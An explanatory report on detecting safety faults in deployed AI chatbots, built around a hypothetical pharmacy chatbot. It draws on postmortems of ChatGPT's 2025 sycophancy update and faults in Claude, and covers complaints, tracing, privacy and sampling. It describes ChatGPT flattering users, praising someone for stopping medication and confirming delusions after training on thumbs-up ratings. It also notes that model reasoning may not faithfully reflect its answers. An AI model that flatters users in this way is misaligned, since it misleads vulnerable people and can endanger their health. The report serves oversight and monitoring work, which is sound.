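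Looser definitions of feedback produce higher counts. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) looked for any feedback that users gave within the chat, in the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange from each of two public collections. It found feedback in 454 conversations in one collection and 485 in the other. This sample excluded conversations with a single question, in which users can't give feedback this way. At Google, a third of conversations were of this kind.

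The pharmacy would have many such conversations, probably including the one about warfarin. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats a user's quitting after a reply as a sign that the reply was probably poor. That makes sense for a chatbot meant to keep a conversation going, but pharmacy customers also leave after a good answer. The 99,950 customers who got safe answers and the 50 who got dangerous ones would mostly leave in the same way.

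Indirect signals can therefore catch problems that customers notice but don't bother to report, but not problems they haven't noticed. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. They recommend using the mood score to pick out conversations worth reading. At the pharmacy, it would probably flag the customers who got no useful answer and miss most of those who got a confident wrong one.

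### What complaints do well

Still, users find faults that no tester had thought of. A judge can only check for the kinds of breach that somebody has described to it. The pharmacy's customers include people who split tablets to save money, fast for Ramadan or give human medicines to their dogs, and they will ask questions the safety team didn't anticipate.

Dai and colleagues' central argument for collecting reports from the public is that people have knowledge of their own work and lives that a central evaluation lacks. In one of their examples, hospital staff report an AI scribe's mistakes, and the combined reports show that it tends to make them when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. A pharmacist could have written a test for this, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

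A complaint can also include what happened after the conversation ended. The pharmacy's records contain the question about ibuprofen and the answer, but only the customer can add that she took the tablets for a week and ended up in hospital, or that she asked her doctor first and came to no harm.

Users can also say what they mind, which logs don't record. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the reports showed that YouTube's own recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the regretted videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube already had the volunteers' viewing records, but those records did not show which videos they regretted.

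These strengths depend on people having somewhere to report. Without a proper channel, they turn to social media, where the funny and outrageous complaints are the ones that spread. Dai and colleagues point out that a serious fault may never get attention there if it affects a small group and looks dull in a screenshot. A missing drug warning could go unnoticed for this reason.

### How a reporting channel can feed a dashboard

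The simplest improvement is to sort the complaints. Suppose the pharmacy's staff put all complaints about unsafe medical advice in a separate category, and that 1% of breaches still lead to a complaint. The category would receive an average of 0.7 complaints in a normal week and 3.5 each week after the faulty edit. It would receive three or more in about 3% of normal weeks and about 68% of weeks after the edit. The team would probably detect the problem within two weeks, compared with more than 13 years using the unsorted total. Detection would take longer if customers were slow to fall ill or to complain.

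Two American reporting systems show why counting complaints matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. That may help the customer. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from such patterns. By contrast, officials using the country's vaccine reporting system compare how often people report a side effect after a given vaccine with how often they would expect such reports anyway. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of the pooled reports helped to show that the extra risk was in younger men.

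A channel of this second kind needs some planning. Dai and colleagues list the main choices, and for the pharmacy they might come out like this:

- **Where people report.** A "report a problem" link sits beside every answer, since Rao and colleagues note that people don't report if it is too much trouble or if they don't know that they can.
- **Who can report.** Relatives, carers and the chain's own pharmacists can use it as well as customers, which brings in some of the harm to third parties.
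- **What a report contains.** The customer writes a sentence or two, and the software attaches the stored record of the conversation (with the customer's consent).
- **Who reads it.** A pharmacist confirms whether the answer was unsafe, so that the dashboard can show confirmed breaches apart from unconfirmed reports.

The dashboard shows reports per 100,000 conversations, by category, next to the usual level. Someone has to mark on the same graph when the company moved the reporting link or a newspaper wrote about the chatbot, because either could double the reports while the answers stayed the same. Different groups also report at different rates. If older customers seldom use the link, a low count from them doesn't mean they get safer answers.

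A confirmed report is most useful for finding other cases of the same mistake. After one complaint about warfarin and ibuprofen, the team can search the stored conversations for every answer that approved the pair without a warning. The search might find 30 such answers in the past week, all given to customers who hadn't noticed a problem. An engineer can add the pattern to the judge's rules the same day, and the team then no longer needs a customer to spot that mistake.

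## What happened when users noticed faults first?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their systems far more than a pharmacy chain could, yet users have still found faults before the companies did. The companies have published detailed accounts of three such episodes. Each time, the test results looked fine despite the fault, and repairs took from three days to more than a month. Only the OpenAI episode clearly involved safety. In the other two, Claude's answers got worse without becoming obviously dangerous.

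### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

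One change in the April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Suppose someone writes that he has stopped taking his tablets and feels great. One reply might congratulate him, and another might ask whether his doctor knows. If users give more thumbs-ups to congratulations, the new signal pushes the model toward congratulating people.

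OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurement of how much the thumbs data contributed.

OpenAI's standard test questions gave generally good results. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-ups among their measures, which gave an unfair advantage to a model trained to get them. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to public sets of test questions about flattery that OpenAI could have found.

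Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the numbers over their impression. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers released it because users in the A/B test had come back more often. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone named the problem in advance, but in both of them the company gave good numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

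Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that users started posting examples of ChatGPT's flattery over the weekend. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, describes a user who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and got the reply, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Another user claimed to have steered a trolley into several animals to save a toaster, and ChatGPT praised the choice. Both accounts come from the users themselves. OpenAI declined to comment on the one about medication but agreed that the update had been far too flattering.

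By Sunday, April 27, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. It edited the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after completing the release. The rollback took about another day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay exposed many of them to the faulty version.

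OpenAI promised to test for flattery before releases, to let bad behavior block a release even if its metrics looked good, and to let some users try new versions early. In July 2025, Georgetown Law could find no independent confirmation that it had done any of this. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided some evidence. The company had begun to score answers for flattery and use the scores in training. It had also measured flattery in a random sample of real answers, and found 69% less among free users and 75% less among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI, but a sample like this can reveal flattery that users enjoy.

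### Three infrastructure faults in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the machines and software that run its models. The first began on August 5, 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. If a user's request went to a wrong server, their next one would probably go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

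The other two faults date from August 25 and 26. One was a wrong setting that made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The remaining fault was in Anthropic's code for picking the next piece of text from the model's high-scoring candidates. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the top candidates, and under some conditions it lost the best one. An old workaround had been hiding this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

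Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says the tests missed the faults mainly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still pass, and because the scores varied too much by chance. A discussion copied on the site frontpage shows how large this variation can be. In January 2026, an outside group was running 50 programming tasks a day on Claude Code, and its threshold for a significant daily change was 14%. A co-author of the original benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

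The faults were also hard to reproduce. With the lost-candidates fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The routing fault existed only on the live service, where Anthropic was not yet running quality tests continuously.

Users began complaining in early August. For about three weeks, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, even though the routing fault alone affected 80 requests in 10,000. That is 16 times the rate of unsafe conversations at the pharmacy after its faulty edit. Different users encountered different faults, and many encountered none, so their reports contradicted each other.

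Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody connected the two at first because the change looked routine and the company had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Its privacy rules also slowed the inquiry. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

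Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing the fix on its own service on September 16. In another case, the model Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for only 56.5 hours before Anthropic undid a recent software release, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI.

The developer promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on the live service, and tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

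Anthropic reacts much faster when requests fail outright. A failed request, unlike a poor answer, produces an error that software can count. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to several Claude models began failing at 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026. By 17:29 the company had posted a public notice that it was investigating.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

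The next episode began about six months after the first had ended. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product:

- **March 4.** Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen.
- **March 26.** Engineers set Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later step as well, so Claude carried on with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing.
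- **April 16.** Engineers added an instruction to keep text between tool uses to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more.

The third change is remarkably like the pharmacy's faulty edit.

Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, which the company thought was a good trade-off. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal changes made the bug harder for engineers to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Several weeks of testing showed no drop in scores from the instruction on length. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and, for the first time, removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for two models.

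Users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of the audit's claims, though the symptoms closely fit the three causes in that account.

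Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, thanked a user for one such analysis but attributed the trouble mainly to settings that users could change. When another user insisted that there was more to it, Cherny asked for a report so that the team could see whether there was a fault or the behavior was "within variance". The user who wrote the analysis pointed out that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, so most users had only their memories as evidence. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame, and that some of them felt "gaslit".

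The company restored high effort on April 7, fixed the deletion bug on April 10 and removed the instruction on April 20. The table gives the time from the start of each fault to its fix, which is longer than the detection delay because it includes the repair.

| Fault | Began | Fix began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | April 25, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
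| Stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Lost candidates | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 9 or 10 |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Limit on length | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

The longest delay, 34 days, is weak evidence about detection. Anthropic knew what it had changed and had told users in the program itself, but it misjudged how much they would mind.

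This time the company promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It would also run a broad set of tests for each model after every edit to the instructions. Changes that might make Claude less capable would go out gradually, after a waiting period.

### What became of the promises of 2025

Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests in 2025, but in 2026 its tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and complaints were again hard to tell from normal variation. The 2025 remedies may still have worked where the company applied them. In 2026, Anthropic could confirm immediately that the infrastructure running its models, which had failed in 2025, was sound. The new faults were in the product built around the model: a default setting, the handling of old reasoning and a line of instructions. A deployer such as the pharmacy chain could make the same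 mistakes with a model that its provider runs perfectly.

The 2026 account doesn't report how far Anthropic had carried out its earlier promises. The continuous tests may have missed the new faults or may never have covered Claude Code.

Most of the new promises concern checks before release. Gradual releases would help limit the damage, but the list doesn't include regularly measuring the quality of Claude Code's answers in live use, which could have revealed a decline in March.

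One of the remedies had also been used before. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that the company moved all of its staff to the same setup as its customers within days. Anthropic promised a milder version of this six months later.

### Did the complaints work?

These episodes could equally support relying on users, who found faults that the tests missed. Anthropic says the people who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within three days, faster than many of the teams in the 2025 survey usually found and fixed a fault.

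User complaints can be enough to catch blatant faults in very popular products, but they can miss less obvious ones. When users complained about flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, OpenAI restored an earlier version within days. According to The Decoder, that version also had flattery problems. By March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already receiving emails about conversations in which people felt that ChatGPT understood them as never before. The emails sounded like compliments, but the chatbot had been confirming delusions and even helping with suicide plans. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

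In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that the researchers had made more flattering than normal. The researchers note that this would be expected if companies had already set flattery at the level users prefer. Users would then complain about any increase, but not about the existing level, even if it harmed some of them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in only about 9.5% of the user discussions it examined, and some users valued ChatGPT's flattery as a kind of therapy.

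Relying on complaints also requires a large number of users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had posted an example, there would have been 500 posts. The pharmacy would get only a few relevant complaints a week.

Users can also be wrong. The Codex team had seen no sign of a decline in its own use or main product metrics, and after a week of full-time work it found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, long conversations lost accuracy each time Codex summarised them to save space, and a bug that could make it switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The complaints were therefore partly right, but the team was sorting more than 100 reports a day to find out which parts. In the discussion on frontpage, a developer of another AI product recalled announcing improvements before they had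 gone live and immediately getting praise from users for the better performance.

A new feedback command made the Codex complaints useful by letting engineers trace a report to the exact conversation and the hardware that had handled it. Anthropic had no such link on August 29, when complaints jumped on the same day that the cause occurred.

### What carries over to safety breaches

The faults in Claude could have had safety consequences, since bad code can be insecure. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec. His team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and he warned that beginners would not notice the defects. However, the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of the tasks it gave to the newest Claude model, about the same as the 50% and 51% for two older ones. Veracode was comparing models, so its figures don't isolate the effect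 of the three faults. Neither result shows that the faults harmed anyone.

The same causes can also affect safety. A routing error, a bug that deletes earlier reasoning or an instruction to be brief could remove a safety warning as easily as it spoils a piece of code. Tests too narrow or too noisy to detect a general decline would probably miss a rare unsafe answer too.

Delays would probably be longer for breaches that users can't recognise. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can run the code it writes and often see within minutes that it doesn't work. Some also had months of logs to compare. The pharmacy customer who takes warfarin can't test the answer about ibuprofen. Even programmers lose their advantage when nobody is watching the output. One user quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

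People may notice blatant safety breaches sooner than quality faults, because a single screenshot of a chatbot congratulating someone for stopping their medication is alarming by itself. Safety rules are also easier to apply to individual answers. A pharmacist can tell from one reply that it should have mentioned bleeding, but nobody can show from one reply that Claude has become less intelligent. In this respect, safety monitoring is easier than Anthropic's quality testing was, although the events it has to detect are much rarer.

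The harm from a delay can also be harder to undo at a pharmacy. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits to make up for the bad weeks, and the subscribers' code could be repaired. A pharmacy can't do anything comparable for a customer who has had a serious bleed.

Three episodes also can't show how often users notice faults before a company does. Companies tend to write long public explanations when many customers are angry. They have less reason to publish an explanation of a fault that an alert caught on the first day, and they can't write about faults that nobody has noticed.

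## What does a monitoring system have to record?

A monitoring system has to record enough about each request for someone to work out later why an answer went wrong. The conversation alone is rarely enough, because it doesn't show which part of the chatbot failed. Alerts check for problems that the team chose in advance. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems often fail in ways nobody predicted, so staff need records they can use to investigate questions they think of afterwards. Honeycomb sells software for this, but the faults in Claude and ChatGPT support its argument.

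### One request, field by field

Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin. The chatbot's software searches the company's medicines reference and sends the passages it finds to the model, along with her question and the company's instructions. The model calls a tool that looks up the two medicines in a database of interactions. It then writes an answer, which a filter checks before she sees it.

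Any of these steps could have caused the missing warning:

| What the trace has to hold | A fault that nobody could diagnose without it |
|---|---|
| The customer's question | She wrote "my blood thinner", and the chatbot did not connect this with warfarin |
| The instructions in force | An edit asking for shorter answers made the model drop warnings |
| The documents retrieved | The search found an old leaflet that lacked the warning |
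| The tools called and their results | The interactions database timed out and returned an empty list, which the model took to mean "no interactions" |
| The model's answer, and why it stopped writing | The answer reached a length limit just before the warning |
| The filter's decisions | A filter for violent content deleted the sentence about bleeding |
| The versions of the model and software | The provider put a new model behind an unchanged name |
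| The server route | Only requests sent through one data centre get bad answers |
| The customer's reaction | The answer was right, but her next message shows that she misread it |

Several of these faults would produce the same reply, a friendly yes with no warning, but each needs a different repair. For example, restoring the old instructions would not fix an outdated leaflet.

AI Engineer's *Observability*, a guide for people who build AI software, points out that the stored conversation can differ from what the model received. The software around the model may have added passages, removed text or sent the request to a different model. The monitoring system therefore has to record the model's actual input. It also has to record the exact version of the model, since the same product name can refer to different models in March and June. It can record just a version number for the instructions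 if the company keeps every old version.

The trace also needs a note whenever the software shortens a field or leaves it out. Otherwise, staff may think the search never found a document when the software only failed to record it.

### How separate steps become one trace

The software records each step as a span, with a start time, an end time and details of what happened. Each span carries the identifier of the whole trace, its own identifier and that of its parent, the step that started it. A program can use these identifiers to assemble the spans into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows such a tree for a coding assistant, with the whole run at the top and each use of a model or tool below it. The pharmacy's might look like this, with invented times:

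```
invoke_agent pharmacy-chatbot             3.1 s
    retrieval medicines-reference         0.2 s
    chat (model asks for the lookup)      0.9 s
    execute_tool check_interactions       0.8 s
    chat (model writes the answer)        1.1 s
    filter (company's own addition)       0.1 s
```

The steps in a trace may run on different machines, so each machine has to pass the trace's identifier to the next. The W3C Trace Context web standard defines how. If one service fails to pass the identifier on, the records from before and after that point are still valid, but they form two unconnected traces.

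A trace covers one request, so a customer who asks three questions produces three traces. If she writes "I've taken two, is that all right?", her message is in a different trace from the answer that prompted it. A conversation identifier links the two traces, and Honeycomb tells its customers to put the identifier on every span.

Records can also get lost. The programs that collect them use queues, which discard records when full. If the pharmacy's recorder breaks down completely, the dashboard shows no flags, just as it would on a day with no problems. AI Engineer therefore recommends also monitoring how many records the system drops.

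### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

If every supplier invents its own names for these fields, the pharmacy has to translate between them. OpenTelemetry is developing common names, which it calls semantic conventions. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of the fields in the table above, including the question, instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and answer. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, so comparing them would reveal some substitutions. It has no dedicated field for a filter's decision or a customer's reaction, so the pharmacy would have to add its own.

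*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) also describes a standard place for an evaluator's score and explanation. The pharmacy could use it to attach a judge's flag to the answer the judge read. OpenTelemetry only carries the result, so the company still has to supply the judge.

The conventions are not final. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang reports that it had made no official release from there by August 21. Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* on December 4 that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. Greptime (2026) lists a version that already replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a later one that first added a span for retrieving documents. A dashboard that looks for an old name after an update may find nothing and show a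 zero. Holloran, a software developer, advises teams to keep their recording software on a fixed version so that names change only when they choose to update.

Providers can also use the same name for different measurements. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and providers can reuse work on tokens they have processed recently. OpenAI includes these reused tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out. If the pharmacy recorded these counts without adjusting them and switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, its customers' questions would suddenly seem much shorter.

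Setting up recording for each new framework (a ready-made toolkit for building AI software) also takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results.

For safety, OpenTelemetry's default settings matter more than the field names it standardizes. Under its conventions, recording software should leave out instructions, questions and answers unless the user opts in, because these texts are often long and sensitive. The contents of tool calls are also optional. By default, a team gets model names, token counts and durations, which are enough to graph response times but don't include the text a judge needs to review.

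OpenTelemetry suggests that live services handling sensitive data or large volumes of data store the texts separately and keep only a reference in the trace. The company can then let many engineers see the timings but very few people read the conversations. Holloran's practical reason for separate storage is that a tracing supplier probably controls access less strictly than the company does for its own database.

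### What agents add

Suppose the pharmacy now lets the chatbot order repeat prescriptions. The chatbot has become an agent, and it can breach safety through what it does as well as what it writes.

A mistake may occur many steps before the harm it causes. AI Engineer gives an example in which an agent changes an item using a quantity of 1,000, while a comparable run used 10. The tool did as instructed and every check passed, so the last step looks fine. Comparing the runs shows that they first differ where the model proposed the quantity, so the proposal is the most likely cause. Engineers can test this by changing only that step and checking whether the outcome changes.

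The pharmacy's trace of an order for 1,000 tablets would have to show separately what the model proposed, whether the checks approved it, what the software sent and what the ordering system confirmed. A timeout at the last step doesn't prove that the order failed, so an agent that tries again may send the customer two lots of tablets. Rerunning the agent to reproduce a fault could also duplicate an order, so engineers can't do this safely unless they disconnect the agent from the real ordering system.

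An agent system may also use several models, for example one to plan, one to write to the customer and one to check the result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for each agent's name, identifier and version, so staff can tell which agent left out a warning, for example. Many models also write out their reasoning, but AI Engineer cautions against reading it as a faithful account of how a model reached its answer. In experiments, models have given plausible reasons that left out what had influenced them.

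The trace often ends where the company's own systems end. Wang notes that the conventions now cover MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to outside tools. AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which developers could follow a trace through MCP into a server they controlled, but not into one belonging to someone else. If the pharmacy's agent ordered from a wholesaler, the trace would show the order and the reply, but not what the wholesaler's system did in between.

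### Who can see what

No single organisation has all the information. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, distinguish between companies that host models, companies that build applications, users, and people whom the system affects. For the pharmacy, the division looks roughly like this:

| Who | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The text going into and out of the model, for many deployers, and the machines that handled it | What the website did with the answer, and what happened to the customer |
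| The pharmacy chain | The chatbot's purpose, its instructions, documents and tools, and any complaints | The model's training data, the provider's machines and unannounced changes |
| The supplier of a tool | Requests to that tool | The rest of the conversation |
| The customer and her family | What she did with the advice and how she felt afterwards | Everything behind the screen |

Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 index of transparency among AI companies, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers tell them. If the provider saw the answer about ibuprofen, it could not tell whether the reader was a patient or a pharmacist checking a draft, or whether the website printed a standard warning below every answer.

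The pharmacy, by contrast, may see its answers getting worse without being able to tell whether the provider has changed something. During the 2025 routing fault, even a good record of the server route would probably have shown only Anthropic's public address, because the misrouting happened after that point. Rao and colleagues also mention an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, which most deployers don't have, and the team without that access failed.

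The two companies could pool what they know, but logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share their information. Stein and Dunlop add that hosts are reluctant to reveal who uses their models, partly for competitive reasons.

Even the records the pharmacy is entitled to see may be scattered. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* says that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents sends traces to OpenAI by default, although developers can redirect them with a few lines of code. The pharmacy might have records of its model calls at OpenAI, searches at another supplier, filter decisions on its own servers and complaints at the helpdesk.

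Staff can't reliably match these records by time, since clocks on different machines disagree and the chatbot averages about 70 conversations a minute. They need a shared identifier in every log. Storing the identifier that comes with each of the model's answers also helps, because the pharmacy can then ask the provider about a particular answer.

### What privacy costs in detection

A complete trace of the warfarin conversation shows that a particular woman takes a blood thinner, and it may include her name and address. Removing her name may not be enough to hide her identity. Rao and colleagues cite work on AI agents which found that the times and details of activity could still help an outsider identify the user.

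Every way of protecting her privacy also makes faults harder to find or investigate. In 2025, for example, privacy rules slowed an inquiry by Anthropic's engineers. Nobody seems to have measured how many safety breaches each method hides, but the pharmacy's numbers give some idea.

**Redaction** removes personal details from the record. It gives the most protection when the software redacts before recording anything. If the company's own collection program redacts later, the details pass through the company's systems but never reach an outside supplier. Redacting after the data reaches the supplier leaves another copy to delete.

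Removing names and addresses makes problems only slightly harder to detect. But if the software also removes the names of medicines as private health data, the record becomes "Can I take [removed] with [removed]?" and no judge can flag the answer. Age is harder to handle because a date of birth helps to identify someone, but a dose that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for a child. The pharmacy could store an age band instead of the date of birth. Replacing prescription numbers with scrambled codes protects them less than it seems to, because anyone who knows the method can scramble every possible number and compare the results with the stored codes.

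**Short retention** limits what staff can do about a fault they discover late, though it doesn't affect a judge that reads each conversation on the same day. Suppose the pharmacy deletes conversations after 7 days and learns of the faulty edit after 30. The chatbot has given 1,500 unsafe answers by then, and the company can find at most 350 of them, so it can't warn at least 1,150 customers. It can still keep the daily number of flags for years as a baseline, because a total contains no personal details.

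**Restricted access** keeps everything but lets few people read it. While an engineer waits for permission, the edit causes another 40 unsafe conversations each day. The pharmacy could shorten the wait by giving the pharmacist on duty standing permission to open flagged conversations, and it could record each time someone does so.

In **machine reading with grouped summaries**, a model reads every conversation, and staff see only descriptions of groups, such as "about 300 conversations on painkillers and blood thinners". Anthropic's Clio system works like this, and its developers acknowledge a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Suppose the pharmacy's summaries leave out any group of fewer than 25 conversations to protect individuals' privacy. Before the edit, all 10 daily unsafe conversations would be hidden. After it, the 50 daily unsafe conversations would appear if the model put them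 in one group, but not if it split them by pair of medicines into ten groups of five. A summary by topic would also miss the problem unless someone had told the model to look for missing warnings.

### What a 1% sample finds

Companies also protect privacy, and save money, by storing only a random sample of conversations. A 1% sample of the pharmacy's traffic is 1,000 conversations a day, which sounds like plenty. But each of the day's 10 unsafe conversations has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

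1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

On nine days out of ten, the sample would contain no unsafe conversations at all, and even a perfect judge would find nothing. Larger samples do better:

| Share of conversations stored | Chance of at least one unsafe conversation in a day, before the edit (10 a day) | After the edit (50 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

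With a perfect judge, the 1% sample would reveal the change within about two weeks, as would the sorted complaints, which also covered 1% of breaches. The sample's big advantage over complaints is that it is as likely to include a breach the customer can't recognise as one she can.

Software companies often improve on random sampling by keeping every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This would not help with the warfarin answer, which arrived quickly and without a software error. The pharmacy needs a rule based on content. For example, a program could check each conversation as it happens and store all those that mention two medicines. If 2,000 conversations a day mention two medicines, including 8 of the 10 unsafe ones, the program stores 2% of all conversations and 80% of the unsafe ones.

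In that collection, 1 in 250 conversations would be unsafe, which is 40 times the true rate, so AI Engineer advises keeping a separate random sample to estimate how common a fault is. A 1% random sample would contain only about three unsafe conversations a month before the edit. The targeted collection would reveal the change much sooner, because its daily count of unsafe conversations would rise from 8 to 40 if the same share of unsafe conversations still mentioned two medicines.

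## How can software tell that an answer was unsafe?

Software can tell only if someone has turned the safety rule into a question that it can answer from the record. "Give safe advice" is too vague. "Never advise a dose above the label" is much better, but it still leaves gaps. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer to take two 400 mg ibuprofen tablets four times a day. That makes 3,200 mg, and the label on ibuprofen sold without a prescription usually limits adults to 1,200 mg. The judge has to do the multiplication, and it has to know that the customer is an adult. If her doctor prescribed a higher dose, repeating the prescription may not be a breach at all. The pharmacist who writes the rule has to settle such cases in advance, perhaps as a series of questions:

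1. Does the answer recommend an amount of a medicine?
2. How much would the customer take in a day if she followed it?
3. Is that more than the label allows at her age?
4. If so, has she said that a doctor prescribed that amount?

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used a language model to judge a chatbot that answers surgical patients' questions. They instructed the model to check first whether a question was within the chatbot's remit and then whether the answer was good, with tie-breaking rules for awkward cases such as possible emergencies. Two physicians tried the chatbot on 132 made-up questions, and the team revised the instructions where the model and the physicians disagreed.

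Specific questions seem to make judging easier. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and six clinicians judged answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. The judges scored 11 general qualities, mostly on broad scales, and the best model matched the clinicians on only four. The researchers contrast this with OpenAI's HealthBench, in which physicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for each conversation and a model reportedly matched human judges on all 34 criteria evaluated. The two studies also used different questions and models, so the more specific criteria may not explain the whole gap.

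*Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, reports that one judge's scores for medical answers were off by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3 when it had only basic instructions. Examples marked by experts reduced the error to 0.94, and written guidelines reduced it to 0.62.

### Fixed rules

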